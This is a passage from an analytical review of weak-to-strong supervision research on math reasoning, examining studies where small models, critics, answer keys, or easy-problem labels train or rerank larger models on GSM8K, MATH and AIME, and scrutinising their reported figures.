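The strong student first fine-tunes on these responses. It then trains with DPO on pairs in which the weak model's response is always chosen and its own is always rejected. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, let the student overrule the weak model. Always preferring the weak response may be reasonable for chat, where the aim is to pass on a preference. Applied unchanged to GSM8K, the method would train the student to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's wrong solution to its own correct one.

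The experiments were about chat. Models of 3 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families supervised models of 7 and 8 billion. Average win rates on two chat benchmarks rose from 35.2% to 52.7% for the Qwen student and from 26.5% to 41.6% for the Llama student. The weak models had learned their preferences from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked their responses, so they weren't the original source of the preferences that guided the students' improvement.

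The contrastive method was tested on mathematics only to check whether the students lost ability. GSM8K accuracy moved from 80.44% to 80.21% for the Qwen student and from 75.28% to 75.66% for the Llama student, and the changes on MathQA, a multiple-choice set of word problems, were equally small. Plain fine-tuning on weak chat responses lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.2 and 4.2 points. The contrastive method therefore avoided this loss, but there is no evidence yet that it teaches mathematics. A direct test would be easy to set up, because the supervisors in Yang and colleagues' experiments also exist in two versions, before and after fine-tuning on true solutions. The method could work even if the weak model failed to solve most problems, but only if fine-tuning had moved that model towards correct steps more than towards some habit of style.

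### The weak model as critic

Criticizing a solution can be easier than producing one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have the strong model answer a question, the weak model comment on the answer, and the strong model revise. The critic only needs to point in a useful direction, for instance by saying that a condition is missing or a boundary case needs checking, and it can do this without finding the error or knowing the answer.

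They tested this on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition well above GSM8K in difficulty. Qwen3-8B was the strong model and Qwen3-1.7B the critic, with no training of either. The critic solved 40% of the problems by itself. The table gives pass@k, in per cent:

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 71.67 | 81.67 | 81.67 | 83.33 | 86.67 |
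| With critique and revision | 75.00 | 81.67 | 81.67 | 85.00 | 90.00 |

The gain is two problems at both one attempt (45 instead of 43) and sixteen attempts. Jin and colleagues say that critiques help beyond sampling more responses, but the strong model writes two solutions for each attempt with a critique. At equal numbers of strong-model solutions, sampling alone did as well or better every time (for example, 86.67% with sixteen solutions against 85.00% with eight revised ones). Picking the right solution out of several requires an answer key, though, so a single revised answer may still be more useful to a user than two unranked ones.

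The experiment also lacks a version in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. Revising alone might explain the two-problem gain, in which case the weak model contributed nothing.

Jin and colleagues then train the strong model to behave as if it had received the critique. They run the model over the same answer with and without the critique in its prompt, and adjust it so that its word probabilities without the critique match those with it. They keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. This training therefore needs an answer key or another reliable way to check answers, although the critic itself needs no key.

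The paper's experiments did not train on mathematics. On 121 held-out science questions, a 4-billion-parameter student's average accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67% after the sixth of ten epochs, then fell to 39.26% by the last. The paper reports the peak alongside a pass@8 of 76.86% from the last epoch, so the two figures come from different versions of the student.

*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effect of showing a model mistakes from the effect of explaining them. It collected wrong solutions from small Qwen2.5 models, using the true answers to identify them, and had GPT-4o-mini name the type of mistake in each and write a critique. Qwen2.5-72B scored 80.5% on MATH with five ordinary worked examples in its prompt, 81.0% with the weak models' wrong solutions instead, and 81.4% with generic critiques. Critiques that matched the common mistakes of the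 Qwen family raised the score to 84.0%. The wrong solutions therefore helped little until a different model explained what was wrong with them. Yang and colleagues' students had a better solution to compare with instead of an explanation, but they were trained rather than just prompted.

Wu and colleagues also found that small and large models in the same family make similar kinds of mistakes. The rank correlation between models' error types was about 0.9 within a family and 0.45 between Qwen and Llama. This is a concern for Yang and colleagues' procedure, which selects the wrong weak solution as the chosen one when supervisor and student share a mistake. However, models that make similar kinds of mistakes don't necessarily give the same wrong answer to the same problem, and Llama2-7b still helped Llama2-70b on GSM8K.

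### What a theory would have to assume

In the expansion and misfit theories, the student is trained to match labels. In Yang and colleagues' second stage, the student instead judges the supervisor and learns from the difference between two solutions.

The limit on the weak error rate no longer applies, and even a supervisor that was always wrong could provide usable rejected solutions. Instead, the student's confident answers must be right often enough that correctly ranked pairs outweigh the rest. The contrastive method requires that training moved the weak model in the right direction, however low its accuracy. A critic must avoid misleading the student, and the student must be able to recognize and ignore bad advice.

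Neighbours and robustness are still necessary. Training on the roommates problem helps with other problems only if the student applies what it learned about "twice" to them. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that we could define two problems as neighbours if they tend to lead to the same kind of mistake. When they shuffled the mistake labels, so that critiques no longer matched the mistakes, accuracy on MATH fell from 84.0% to 81.6%. This experiment used examples in a prompt, and nobody has measured expansion between such neighbours in training.

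The theories also assume that the student doesn't reproduce the supervisor's errors. Preference training is meant to discourage this directly, but it reinforces errors that the student itself makes confidently.

The assumption that fits preference training worst is that error is measured on single labels. A preference loss measures how the student ranks two long texts, and a student can rank every pair correctly while its own best answer gets worse. This can happen under DPO when both solutions in a pair lose probability to a third. A guarantee about pairs would therefore need a separate argument to cover the answers the student gives.

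## Weak solutions checked against an answer key

With an answer key, an experimenter can discard a weak model's wrong solutions instead of using agreement or confidence to guess which ones are wrong. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained the same students with and without this check, and comparing the results gives an estimate of how much the key helps.

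### Small teachers and three training sets

The teachers were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that another project, SimpleRL-Zoo, had already trained on MATH by reinforcement learning. In that training, a model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the key, and the model's parameters shift to make the right attempts more probable. The students were Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that had not had this training. (The 7B student is a version specialized for mathematics.)

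Each teacher wrote one solution to each training problem, and the problems came from difficulty levels 3 to 5 of MATH. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned students on all of a teacher's solutions, only those with correct final answers, or only those with wrong ones. They tested the students on MATH-500 and four other test sets, including 40 problems from a 2023 AMC competition.

They call a teacher weak if it is smaller than the student, less accurate, or both. On MATH-500, the untrained students solved between 60.2% and 62.2% of problems. The 0.5B and 1.5B teachers solved 32.2% and 59.0%, so they were weaker in both senses. The 7B and 14B teachers solved 77.8% and 80.6%, so they were smaller than their students but far more accurate. When a 14B student learns from the 7B teacher, the supervision is weak only in that the teacher has fewer parameters.

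### Reasoning gap recovered

The study scores its students by the reasoning gap recovered, or RGR:

RGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (accuracy of the same student after reinforcement learning − teacher accuracy)

PGR has the same form as RGR, but its ceiling model is trained to imitate true solutions, while RGR's is trained against the answer key. An RGR of 100% therefore means that training the large model to imitate a small teacher worked as well as training it directly on the key.

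Both measures start from the teacher's accuracy, which is misleading if the student was already better than its teacher. The 7B student solved 60.2% of MATH-500 before training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning. When it was trained instead on all of the 0.5B teacher's solutions, it solved 52.0%. Its RGR is still 41%, because the teacher solved only 32.2%. Measured from the student's own starting point, the recovery is −41%.

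RGR is also misleading when the teacher scores above the ceiling. On the AMC problems, the 7B teacher scored 65.0%, but the ceiling, set by the 14B student after reinforcement learning, was 60.0%, which makes the denominator negative. A student that scored 57.5% then gets an RGR of 150%, while a better one that scored 62.5% gets 50%.

Yuan and colleagues claim in their abstract, which they kept for the 2026 conference version, that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. That figure matches their MATH result for the 7B student and 1.5B teacher after they used the answer key to remove the teacher's wrong solutions. Without the key, the same pair recovered 58%.

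### What the key is worth

The MATH-500 results for all seven pairs, in per cent, were:

| Student (untrained score) | Teacher (its score) | All solutions | Right answers only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (60.2) | 0.5B (32.2) | 52.0 | 69.2 | 17.2 |
| 7B (60.2) | 1.5B (59.0) | 71.2 | 79.0 | 7.8 |
| 14B (62.2) | 1.5B (59.0) | 70.2 | 76.0 | 5.8 |
| 14B (62.2) | 7B (77.8) | 80.0 | 80.8 | 0.8 |
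| 32B (60.4) | 1.5B (59.0) | 70.2 | 76.0 | 5.8 |
| 32B (60.4) | 7B (77.8) | 81.6 | 82.4 | 0.8 |
| 32B (60.4) | 14B (80.6) | 83.6 | 83.8 | 0.2 |

(For the 14B student and 7B teacher, another table in the paper gives 78.8% instead of 80.0% for training on all solutions, which would raise the difference to 2.0 points.)

Checking solutions against the answer key helps most when the teacher is weakest. With the 0.5B teacher, the student lost 8.2 points without the check and gained 9.0 with it. With the 1.5B teacher, the check accounts for about 40% of each student's total gain. With the two larger teachers, students solve one to four more test problems with the check, a difference well within chance for single runs on 500 problems. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the benefit falls less steeply, from 9.9 points with the 0.5B teacher to 1.1 with the 14B.

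The answer key mattered in exactly the pairs where the teacher was less accurate than the untrained student, which are the pairs that resemble supervising a more capable system.

Filtering also changes the training problems, so these differences don't measure the value of correct answers alone. Each teacher wrote one solution per problem, so discarding a wrong solution also discards its problem and leaves a smaller, easier set, as with the filters that use no key. Yuan and colleagues don't give the sizes of their sets, but their training times allow a rough estimate. For the 7B student and 1.5B teacher, they report that fine-tuning on all solutions was 10 times faster than reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on only the correct ones was 25 times faster. The filtered run therefore took about 40% as long as the unfiltered one, which suggests that filtering removed more than half of the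 text. For the 14B student and 7B teacher, the factors were 13 and 17, which suggests that filtering removed about a quarter.

In *Hint Tuning* (2026), keeping only the solutions with right answers mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. This filter reduced 1,000 solutions to 421, and the standard deviation of their lengths fell from about 36,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to about 8,000.

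If losing hard problems hurts the student, as Shi and colleagues argue, then the table understates the value of correct answers. But some of the filter's benefit may come from removing unfinished or rambling text, which would make the table overstate that value. The teachers had to stop after 4,096 tokens, and a solution that hit this limit before reaching an answer would count as wrong. Like Shi and colleagues' experiment, this one had no random subset of the same size to separate these effects.

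### Many cheap solutions or a few expensive ones

The idea of fine-tuning a model on generated solutions that match the key goes back at least to 2022, when Zelikman and others used it to train models on their own solutions. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, asked which model should write the solutions if the computing budget is fixed. Generating a word costs computation roughly in proportion to a model's size, so

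samples from the small model = samples from the large model × (large size / small size)

Their main pair was Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. For every solution from the 27B model they could afford three from the 9B model, and they compared 3 with 1 and 30 with 10 per problem. They discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and measured three properties of what was left:

- Coverage is pass@k on the training problems. On MATH, the small model's was 11% higher at the low budget and 6% higher at the high one.
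- Diversity is the average number of distinct right solutions per problem. The small model's was 86% and 125% higher.
- The false-positive rate is the share of kept solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. The small model's was 7% higher, judged by hand from only 50 solutions per model.

In one false positive, the task was to find the probability that three dice multiply to 180. The right triple is 5, 6 and 6. The model used 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, but listed three outcomes out of 216 and so reached the correct answer, 1/72. Comparing the final answer with the key can't reveal this error. Such errors may be more common on harder problems. On artificial word problems, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that the share of right answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23.

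In the weak-to-strong part of the experiment, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the 27B model on the 9B model's solutions and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the 27B model's own solutions. Training on the 9B model's solutions gave relative gains over the copy of 5.8% and 4.3% on MATH and 1.2% and 1.5% on GSM8K. The false positives did not seem to carry over. According to Gemini 1.5 Pro's grading, models trained on the 9B model's solutions reached right answers by wrong reasoning no more often than those trained on the 27B model's solutions.

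The small model's advantage came from the number of solutions it produced. When Bansal and colleagues took one solution per problem from each model, the small model's solutions produced worse students on both benchmarks. The budget also leaves out the answer key, which makes it possible to pick many right answers out of a large number of unreliable attempts. This filtering matters more when the model writing the solutions is less reliable.

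Bansal and colleagues tested this by removing the answer key, which left more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models with wrong answers. Students trained on the large model's solutions then did slightly better than those trained on the small model's, reversing the main result. Having a language model judge the solutions instead reduced the share of wrong answers to about 25% but did not restore the original order. With a stronger pair, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, the cheaper model kept its advantage without a key. This comparison matched price rather than computation, so Flash produced 35 solutions for each one from Pro. Two of the three students did better when trained on five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem than on 35, perhaps because the larger set contained more wrong solutions.

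Bansal and colleagues also tried to find out whether students benefited from coverage or diversity. Students did best when trained on all the correct solutions from 30 attempts per problem, worse with one correct solution for each problem solved in 30 attempts, and worst with the correct solutions from a single attempt per problem. They conclude that both properties matter, but each step down also reduced the number of training solutions, so quantity alone would explain the results equally well. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, held the number of generated solutions roughly fixed and varied the number of problems. Students trained on 500 problems with 128 attempts each did about as well as students trained on 16,000 problems with four attempts each. This favours quantity over coverage as the explanation, at least once there are a few hundred problems.

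The advantage of training on the smaller model's solutions does not always hold outside mathematics. On programming tasks, where unit tests replaced the answer key, Bansal and colleagues found that the 27B model learned about equally well from either model's solutions at the low sampling budget. At the high budget, where the two models solved a similar share of the tasks, a separate 7B student learned better from the larger model's solutions.

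Later work partly supports the idea that a stronger writer isn't always a better teacher. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) found that larger models wrote more accurate training material, but small students learned no more from it than from material written by a model of their own family, which took 63% to 77% less computation to generate. The paper's explanation, much like Yang and colleagues', is that a model learns better from text close to its own. The students were the small models, so this doesn't replicate Bansal and colleagues' weak-to-strong result. In *Allspark* (2026), the weak model helps the larger one during use rather than training. A small model trained by reinforcement learning takes turns with a larger, unchanged model in writing a solution, and accuracy rises in several settings.

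### Solutions with only wrong answers

If right answers are what makes a weak teacher useful, students should learn little from its wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues trained one student of each size on wrong solutions alone. The MATH-500 scores were:

| | 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 14B student, 7B teacher | 32B student, 14B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.2 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| All solutions | 71.2 | 78.8 | 83.6 |
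| Right answers only | 79.0 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 70.2 | 78.2 | 83.2 |

All three students improved on all five benchmarks. On MATH, training on wrong answers produced 53%, 86% and 97% of the gain from training on right ones for the three students. The paper also states that the 7B student's average was higher with wrong answers only than with all solutions, but its table shows a lower average (43.8% against 45.6%).

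A solution with a wrong answer can still be mostly right. In one example from the paper, a problem asks for the last digit of the number of certain chains of subsets. The weak teacher finds the correct sum, 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰, but takes 5¹⁰ to end in 0 instead of 5, and so answers 0 instead of 5. A student could still learn a good deal from this solution. The trained student miscounts the choices for each element and adds up 1¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ + … + 10¹⁰, although Yuan and colleagues present its solution as keeping the teacher's structure and correcting its arithmetic. The student's sum is wrong but also ends in 5, so an answer key would accept its solution and reject the teacher's, which is better.

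The comparison between right and wrong answers has the same weakness as the filter. With one solution per problem, the two sets contain different problems, and the harder ones are in the set of wrong answers. The sets also differ in size. If the 14B teacher was about as accurate on the training problems as on the test problems, only about a fifth of its solutions were wrong.

Two other studies removed parts of this confound. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) compared a model trained on 4,600 solutions with wrong answers to one trained on 4,600 solutions with right answers. The first averaged 63.1% across benchmarks, 3.2 points lower than the second. Replacing 70% of the digits in the training solutions also lowered the average only slightly, to 62%.

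Yu and colleagues went further and drew both sets from the same problems. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 competition-style problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 right solutions and 25,778 wrong ones, and trained separate copies of several models on each set. Across five mathematics benchmarks, models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones and kept 94.7% of the gain. (The problems are still not perfectly matched. One that the teacher solved 15 times out of 16 contributes 15 solutions to the right set and one to the wrong set, so the wrong set leans towards hard problems.)

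They also tested the students on the training problems. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of them. It solved 36.4% after training on correct solutions and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. This comes close to directly measuring pseudolabel correction, because the student gets problems right after seeing only wrong answers to them. The measurement is slightly inexact because the test probably included some problems that the teacher solved all 16 times, and the set of wrong solutions contained none for those problems.

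However, Yu and colleagues' teacher solved 46% of the problems, far more than the untrained 4B student, so it was not weak. Their result is about learning from a competent model's mistakes, and a student may learn less from a poor model's mistakes.

### Well-formed reasoning, or earlier use of the key

Yuan and colleagues conclude from such results that a teacher's ability to produce well-formed, step-by-step reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy. Their main evidence is a comparison between teachers trained with reinforcement learning and untuned models. The 1.5B teacher trained with reinforcement learning and the untuned 32B model score about the same on MATH (59.0% and 60.4%). The 7B student scored 71.2% after training on the small teacher's solutions and 67.2% after training on the untuned model's. On Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate questions, the student scored about 37.5%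 and 28.3%. Increasing the untuned teacher's size from 1.5B to 32B brought no meaningful improvement.

This is good evidence against teacher size as the explanation, but the evidence against teacher accuracy is weaker, because among the teachers trained with reinforcement learning, the more accurate ones produced better students. On MATH, the 32B student scored 70.2% with the 1.5B teacher, 81.6% with the 7B and 83.6% with the 14B. The gain from the 7B to the 14B teacher is smaller, but a student near 84% also has less room to improve.

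It's also unclear whether well-formed reasoning is what separates the two kinds of teacher. Yuan and colleagues classify teachers by whether they went through reinforcement learning, which changes accuracy, length and style together. They don't measure the form of the solutions across teachers and relate it to the students' results.

That training used the answer key, and it raised the 14B model's score on MATH-500 by 18.4 points, from 62.2% before reinforcement learning to 80.6% afterwards. All of this gain came before the model wrote any solutions for the 32B student. The teachers had also trained on MATH problems, and the students' problems follow the same project's selection, so a teacher may have practised on the problems it later solved for its student. Even the condition that uses all solutions therefore depends on the key. Filtering the 14B teacher's solutions added only 0.2 points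 because training with the key had already provided most of the benefit.

The 7B student's results allow a rough estimate of the combined effect of both uses of the answer key. The student scored 60.2% before training, 67.2% with unfiltered solutions from the untuned 32B model, 71.2% with unfiltered solutions from the 1.5B teacher, and 79.0% with only that teacher's correct solutions. If the size of an untuned teacher makes as little difference as the paper reports, about 12 points of the total 18.8-point gain depend on the key. Fine-tuning on a teacher's correct solutions may be 25 times faster than reinforcement learning, but only for someone who already has a teacher trained with reinforcement learning.

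### What is left to explain

In terms of the expansion theory, checking against the key reduces the weak error rate on the labelled problems to zero, apart from false positives and faulty entries in the key. This automatically satisfies the theory's first assumption, that the weak error rate is below one half. The student can no longer copy wrong answers, though it can still copy bad reasoning. Since no wrong labels are left to correct, the student's success on those problems is not evidence of pseudolabel correction.

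The theory can still explain a gain through coverage expansion, from the problems the teacher solved to the ones it failed. With no wrong labels, Lang and colleagues' bound becomes simpler:

error on discarded problems ≤ error on kept problems / c

where c is the expansion constant. A robust student that gets 10% of its kept problems wrong, with c at 0.6, would get at most 17% of the discarded ones wrong. Nobody has measured c for these problems, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how their students did on the discarded ones. From the test scores, the 7B student trained on the 0.5B teacher's right solutions must have solved at least 55% of the problems that teacher got wrong. But by the same arithmetic, it had solved at least 41% of them before any training.

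Expansion from right answers can't be the whole explanation, because students also improved when they saw only wrong answers. The theory offers no guarantee when every label is wrong, and a student that fitted those labels perfectly would score zero on its training problems. One reason this doesn't happen may be that wrong answers to different problems have little in common, so the student would have to memorize each one, while the way of setting out a solution recurs in every example and is much easier to learn.

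Yu and colleagues propose that students mainly learn to break a problem down, link the steps and keep going. To test this, they trained an 8B model on 444 problems and a 14B model on 643, using only problems that the model could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The models still improved on other benchmarks, although they can have learned little from the answers themselves. Yuan and colleagues' data on solution length also fit this proposal. On the AMC problems, the untrained 32B student wrote about 600 tokens per solution, and after training on the 1.5B teacher's solutions it wrote about 1,370. Length alone doesn't determine accuracy, though. After reinforcement learning, the same student wrote only about 1,120 tokens per solution but scored 72.5%, compared with 52.5% after learning from the small teacher.

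The 0.5B teacher is the hardest case for this explanation. Its solutions lowered the 7B student's score when all of them were included and raised it when only the correct ones were, so correctness clearly mattered. But the effect may have been partly indirect. If the solutions with wrong answers were also the worst written, filtering with the answer key would have removed bad writing along with wrong answers. Training a student only on the 0.5B teacher's wrong solutions would help settle this, but Yuan and colleagues ran the wrong-answer experiment only with the most accurate teacher they paired with each student.

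## Answer keys for easy problems only

A supervisor may have a correct answer key that doesn't cover the hard problems, much like a mathematics teacher who can mark school exercises but not research papers. In the experiments below, the student gets true solutions up to some level of difficulty, and the experimenter tests it on harder problems. Almost all the labels are right, but the hard problems have none, whereas Burns and colleagues gave their student a label for every example, many of them wrong.

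Shi and colleagues' confidence filter removed hard problems but left some wrong labels, so it was hard to tell whether the missing problems or the wrong labels held the student back. A true answer key for the easy problems removes the wrong labels, which makes the effect of missing hard problems easier to see. But these experiments can't show how well a student learns from a supervisor that makes mistakes.

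### Easy examples in the prompt

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were human measures: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking a question requires, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how badly models with about 7 billion parameters predicted the right answer. A question that was hard by one measure was often not hard by another.

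There were four tasks: grade-school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts, and GSM8K. On GSM8K, problems with two or three steps counted as easy and those with six or more as hard. The main measure was the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with no examples)

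SGR compares three accuracies, all measured on hard test questions. If a model scores 10% with no examples, 34% after easy examples and 40% after hard ones, its SGR is (34 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 80%. Unlike PGR, SGR uses the strong model's accuracy without examples as its baseline, so it doesn't count ability the model already had.

With eight or ten examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70b had an SGR between 70% and 100% on every task, but most of these estimates are very uncertain. The GSM8K estimate, from 333 hard problems, was 79% plus or minus 60 points, and the estimate for the trivia questions was 72% plus or minus 93 points. Only the grade-school science questions had a narrow interval, at 96% plus or minus 10 points when split by grade.

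On GSM8K problems of all levels, Llama-2-70b scored 4.8% with no examples and 56.2% with eight correct ones. Yang and colleagues got 56.5% from the same model with four of Gemma-2b's solutions, most of which were probably wrong. If wrong examples can close most of the gap, closing it with easy examples is weak evidence that the model learned anything from them that applies to hard problems. Hase and colleagues argue that their results reflect more than learning the format of the task, because trivial questions in the right format didn't work as well as the best real examples, but they ran that check on the multiple-choice and trivia questions, not on GSM8K.

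They also tested when easy labels are a better use of a labeling budget. They trained a linear classifier on Llama-2-70b's internal representations and assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one. For the same money, training on easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard ones more often than not. In another test, on the high-school and college questions, they made the hard labels wrong twice as often as the easy ones. Easy questions became the better choice once the error rates reached 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones. Both ratios are assumptions, but plausible ones, since experts make more mistakes on harder questions.

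The benefit declined as the gap in difficulty widened. On college questions, SGR was 97% with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade science questions and 57% with third-grade ones.

### Students trained on levels 1 to 3

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the design to MATH. They supplied problems, solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the problems for levels 4 and 5. They tested on MATH-500, which has 238 problems at the easy levels and 262 at the hard ones. The students were the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model with extra pretraining on mathematical text.

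The solutions in MATH skip many steps, so Sun and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by other models. One set came from Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset, for which a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions and people marked each step. The other came from MetaMath, a dataset with solutions written by ChatGPT. The supervision on easy problems therefore came partly from models much stronger than the students.

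The first comparison was between students fine-tuned only on easy problems and students fine-tuned on all five levels. The figures are per cent of MATH-500 solved with one greedy answer per problem:

| | Easy levels only | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, PRM800K | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| 7B, MetaMath | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| 34B, PRM800K | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| 34B, MetaMath | 32.2 | 35.4 |

Leaving out the solutions to hard problems lowered scores by at most 3.2 points. On the hard test problems alone, it did not lower the 7B model's score. With PRM800K, the student trained on easy levels solved 12.2% of them (32 of 262), the student trained on all levels 9.9% (26), and a student trained only on hard levels 13.0% (34). These differences are only a few problems, so the order may well be due to chance.

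This result could mean that lessons from easy problems carry over almost completely, or that this kind of fine-tuning does little for a 7B model on hard problems, whichever solutions it sees. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the strong ceiling is so low, at one hard problem solved in ten.

### Reward models trained on easy problems

Sun and colleagues expected more from evaluators than from generators, on the principle that judging a solution is easier than writing one. They trained three kinds of reward model, using labels from the easy levels only:

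- The outcome reward model, like Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. It trains on 32 of the generator's solutions to each problem.
- The process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct. In PRM800K the step labels come from people. For MetaMath's problems they come from Math-Shepherd, a dataset that estimates a step's quality by having a model continue from it and checking the final answers.
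- The combined model trains on both kinds of data, so it scores the steps and the final answer.

On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong cases, where guessing gives 50%, the combined 7B model correctly judged 79.8% of steps and 74.4% of whole solutions. On whole solutions, the outcome model reached 71.7% and the process model 63.5%. All three models are far from perfect, but some ways of using them tolerate many mistakes.

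Suppose a generator writes five solutions to a problem whose answer is 10. Three end in 36, with scores of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and two end in 10, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Majority voting picks 36, by three votes to two. Best-of-n takes the solution with the highest score, which also ends in 36. Weighted voting adds up the scores behind each answer and picks 10, by 1.1 to 0.9. One overrated solution can decide best-of-n, but in weighted voting it has to outweigh everything else. (To get one score per solution, Sun and colleagues multiplied the step scores for weighted voting and took the lowest for best-of-n.)

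The answers in this example come from a level-5 problem in the paper. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel a hallway, and the question is how long the hallway is in metres. The wrong answer, 36, got 139 votes, and the correct answer, 10, got 99. The wrong solutions set 1/2.5 equal to x/90, which ignores the difference in units. Their scores added up to 11.3, an average of 0.08, while those of the correct solutions added up to 23.7, an average of 0.24. Weighted voting therefore chose 10, even though the reward model gave the correct solutions low scores, because those scores were on average about three times as high as the wrong solutions' scores.

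Weighted voting did better than best-of-n in these experiments. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because, on hard problems, a fairly weak reward model gives its top score to too many solutions that only look good. They also found that a 7B reward model improved the results of the 34B generator. This is weak-to-strong supervision, since the supervisor is smaller than the generator and limited to labels for easy problems.

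The main result is 52.5% on MATH-500, achieved by using a reward model to rerank 1,024 solutions per problem from the 34B model. Most of the improvement over a single answer needed no reward model. Majority voting over 256 solutions raised the 34B model trained on easy PRM800K solutions from 24.8% to 46.0%. The reward model and the additional samples account for the other 6.5 points.

Sun and colleagues report that the advantage of weighted voting over majority voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. They show this for MATH only in charts, but give figures for a similar experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems. They trained a 34B generator and an outcome reward model only on the introductory problems. Picking the best of 16 programs instead of taking one raised accuracy from 21% to 30% on introductory problems, from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview-level problems, and from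 0 to 3% on competition problems. The interview-level gain is 22 problems out of 300, which is large enough to take seriously.

The reward model became less reliable as the problems got harder. At least one of 16 programs was correct on 44.0%, 18.3% and 8.0% of the problems at the three levels, from easiest to hardest. When at least one was correct, the reward model found a correct program about 68%, 58% and 38% of the time, although the last figure is based on eight problems. The 7B models showed no such decline.

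### Where the reinforcement-learning gains fell

Reranking improves the answer a user gets but leaves the generator unchanged. Sun and colleagues therefore also used the process reward model as a source of reward in training. They did this with an iterated form of DPO, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model keeps writing new solutions and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. On easy questions, the reward could combine the answer key with the reward model. On hard questions, it came from the reward model alone. The results for the 7B model were:

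| Data and method | Questions | Key used for | Process reward model | Easy test | Hard test | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, fine-tuning | easy | easy | no | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| PRM800K, PPO | easy | easy | no | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| PRM800K, PPO | all | easy | yes | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| PRM800K, PPO | all | all | no | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| MetaMath, fine-tuning | easy | easy | no | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
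| MetaMath, PPO | easy | easy | no | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| MetaMath, DPO | easy | easy | yes | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath, DPO | all | easy | yes | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| MetaMath, PPO | all | easy | yes | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath, PPO | all | all | no | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

(The paper's earlier comparison gives 30.0% instead of 28.8% for the student fine-tuned on easy MetaMath data.)

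The paper's abstract highlights the 34.0%, achieved with human supervision only on easy problems. That is 26 more test problems than with fine-tuning, 23 easy and 3 hard. With PRM800K, PPO using the reward model gained 48 problems, 41 easy and 7 hard. Reinforcement learning made the student considerably better at easy problems, the only kind for which it had an answer key, but hardly better at hard ones.

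It is also unclear whether the hard questions helped. Both PPO runs with the reward model also used the hard questions, so comparing them with PPO on easy questions can't separate the two effects. Only the two DPO runs on MetaMath differ in the questions alone. When Sun and colleagues added the hard questions, accuracy on hard test problems fell from 16.0% to 10.7%, below the student's starting accuracy. This result is hard to interpret, because they say they form a DPO pair only if two solutions differ by more than 1 in total score. The reward model's score runs from 0 to 1, so without an answer key no hard question could produce a pair. Sun and colleagues must have handled the hard questions in some other way, but they don't explain how.

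The process reward model may contribute more to the result than the hard questions do, since DPO with the reward model reached 34.0% without using any of them. This is still useful, but it is a result about better training on easy problems.

Sun and colleagues emphasize that their best student beat models trained with the key for all five levels. On both datasets in the table, PPO with the full key did worse on hard problems than PPO with only the easy part. More correct information shouldn't hurt, so the training method is probably the cause. A 7B model rarely solves a level-5 problem, and if every attempt fails, they all get the same mark and the model has nothing to learn from. The model trained with the full key is therefore not a useful ceiling, so Sun and colleagues chose not to compute a measure like PGR. An earlier model trained on all levels scored 33.0%, only five test problems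 fewer than 34.0%.

The experiment also used answers to hard problems in a small way. Sun and colleagues decided when to stop reinforcement learning by measuring accuracy on a validation set of 500 problems from all five levels. A supervisor without answers to hard problems couldn't do this, and it could have affected the results, since the gains were only three to seven hard problems.

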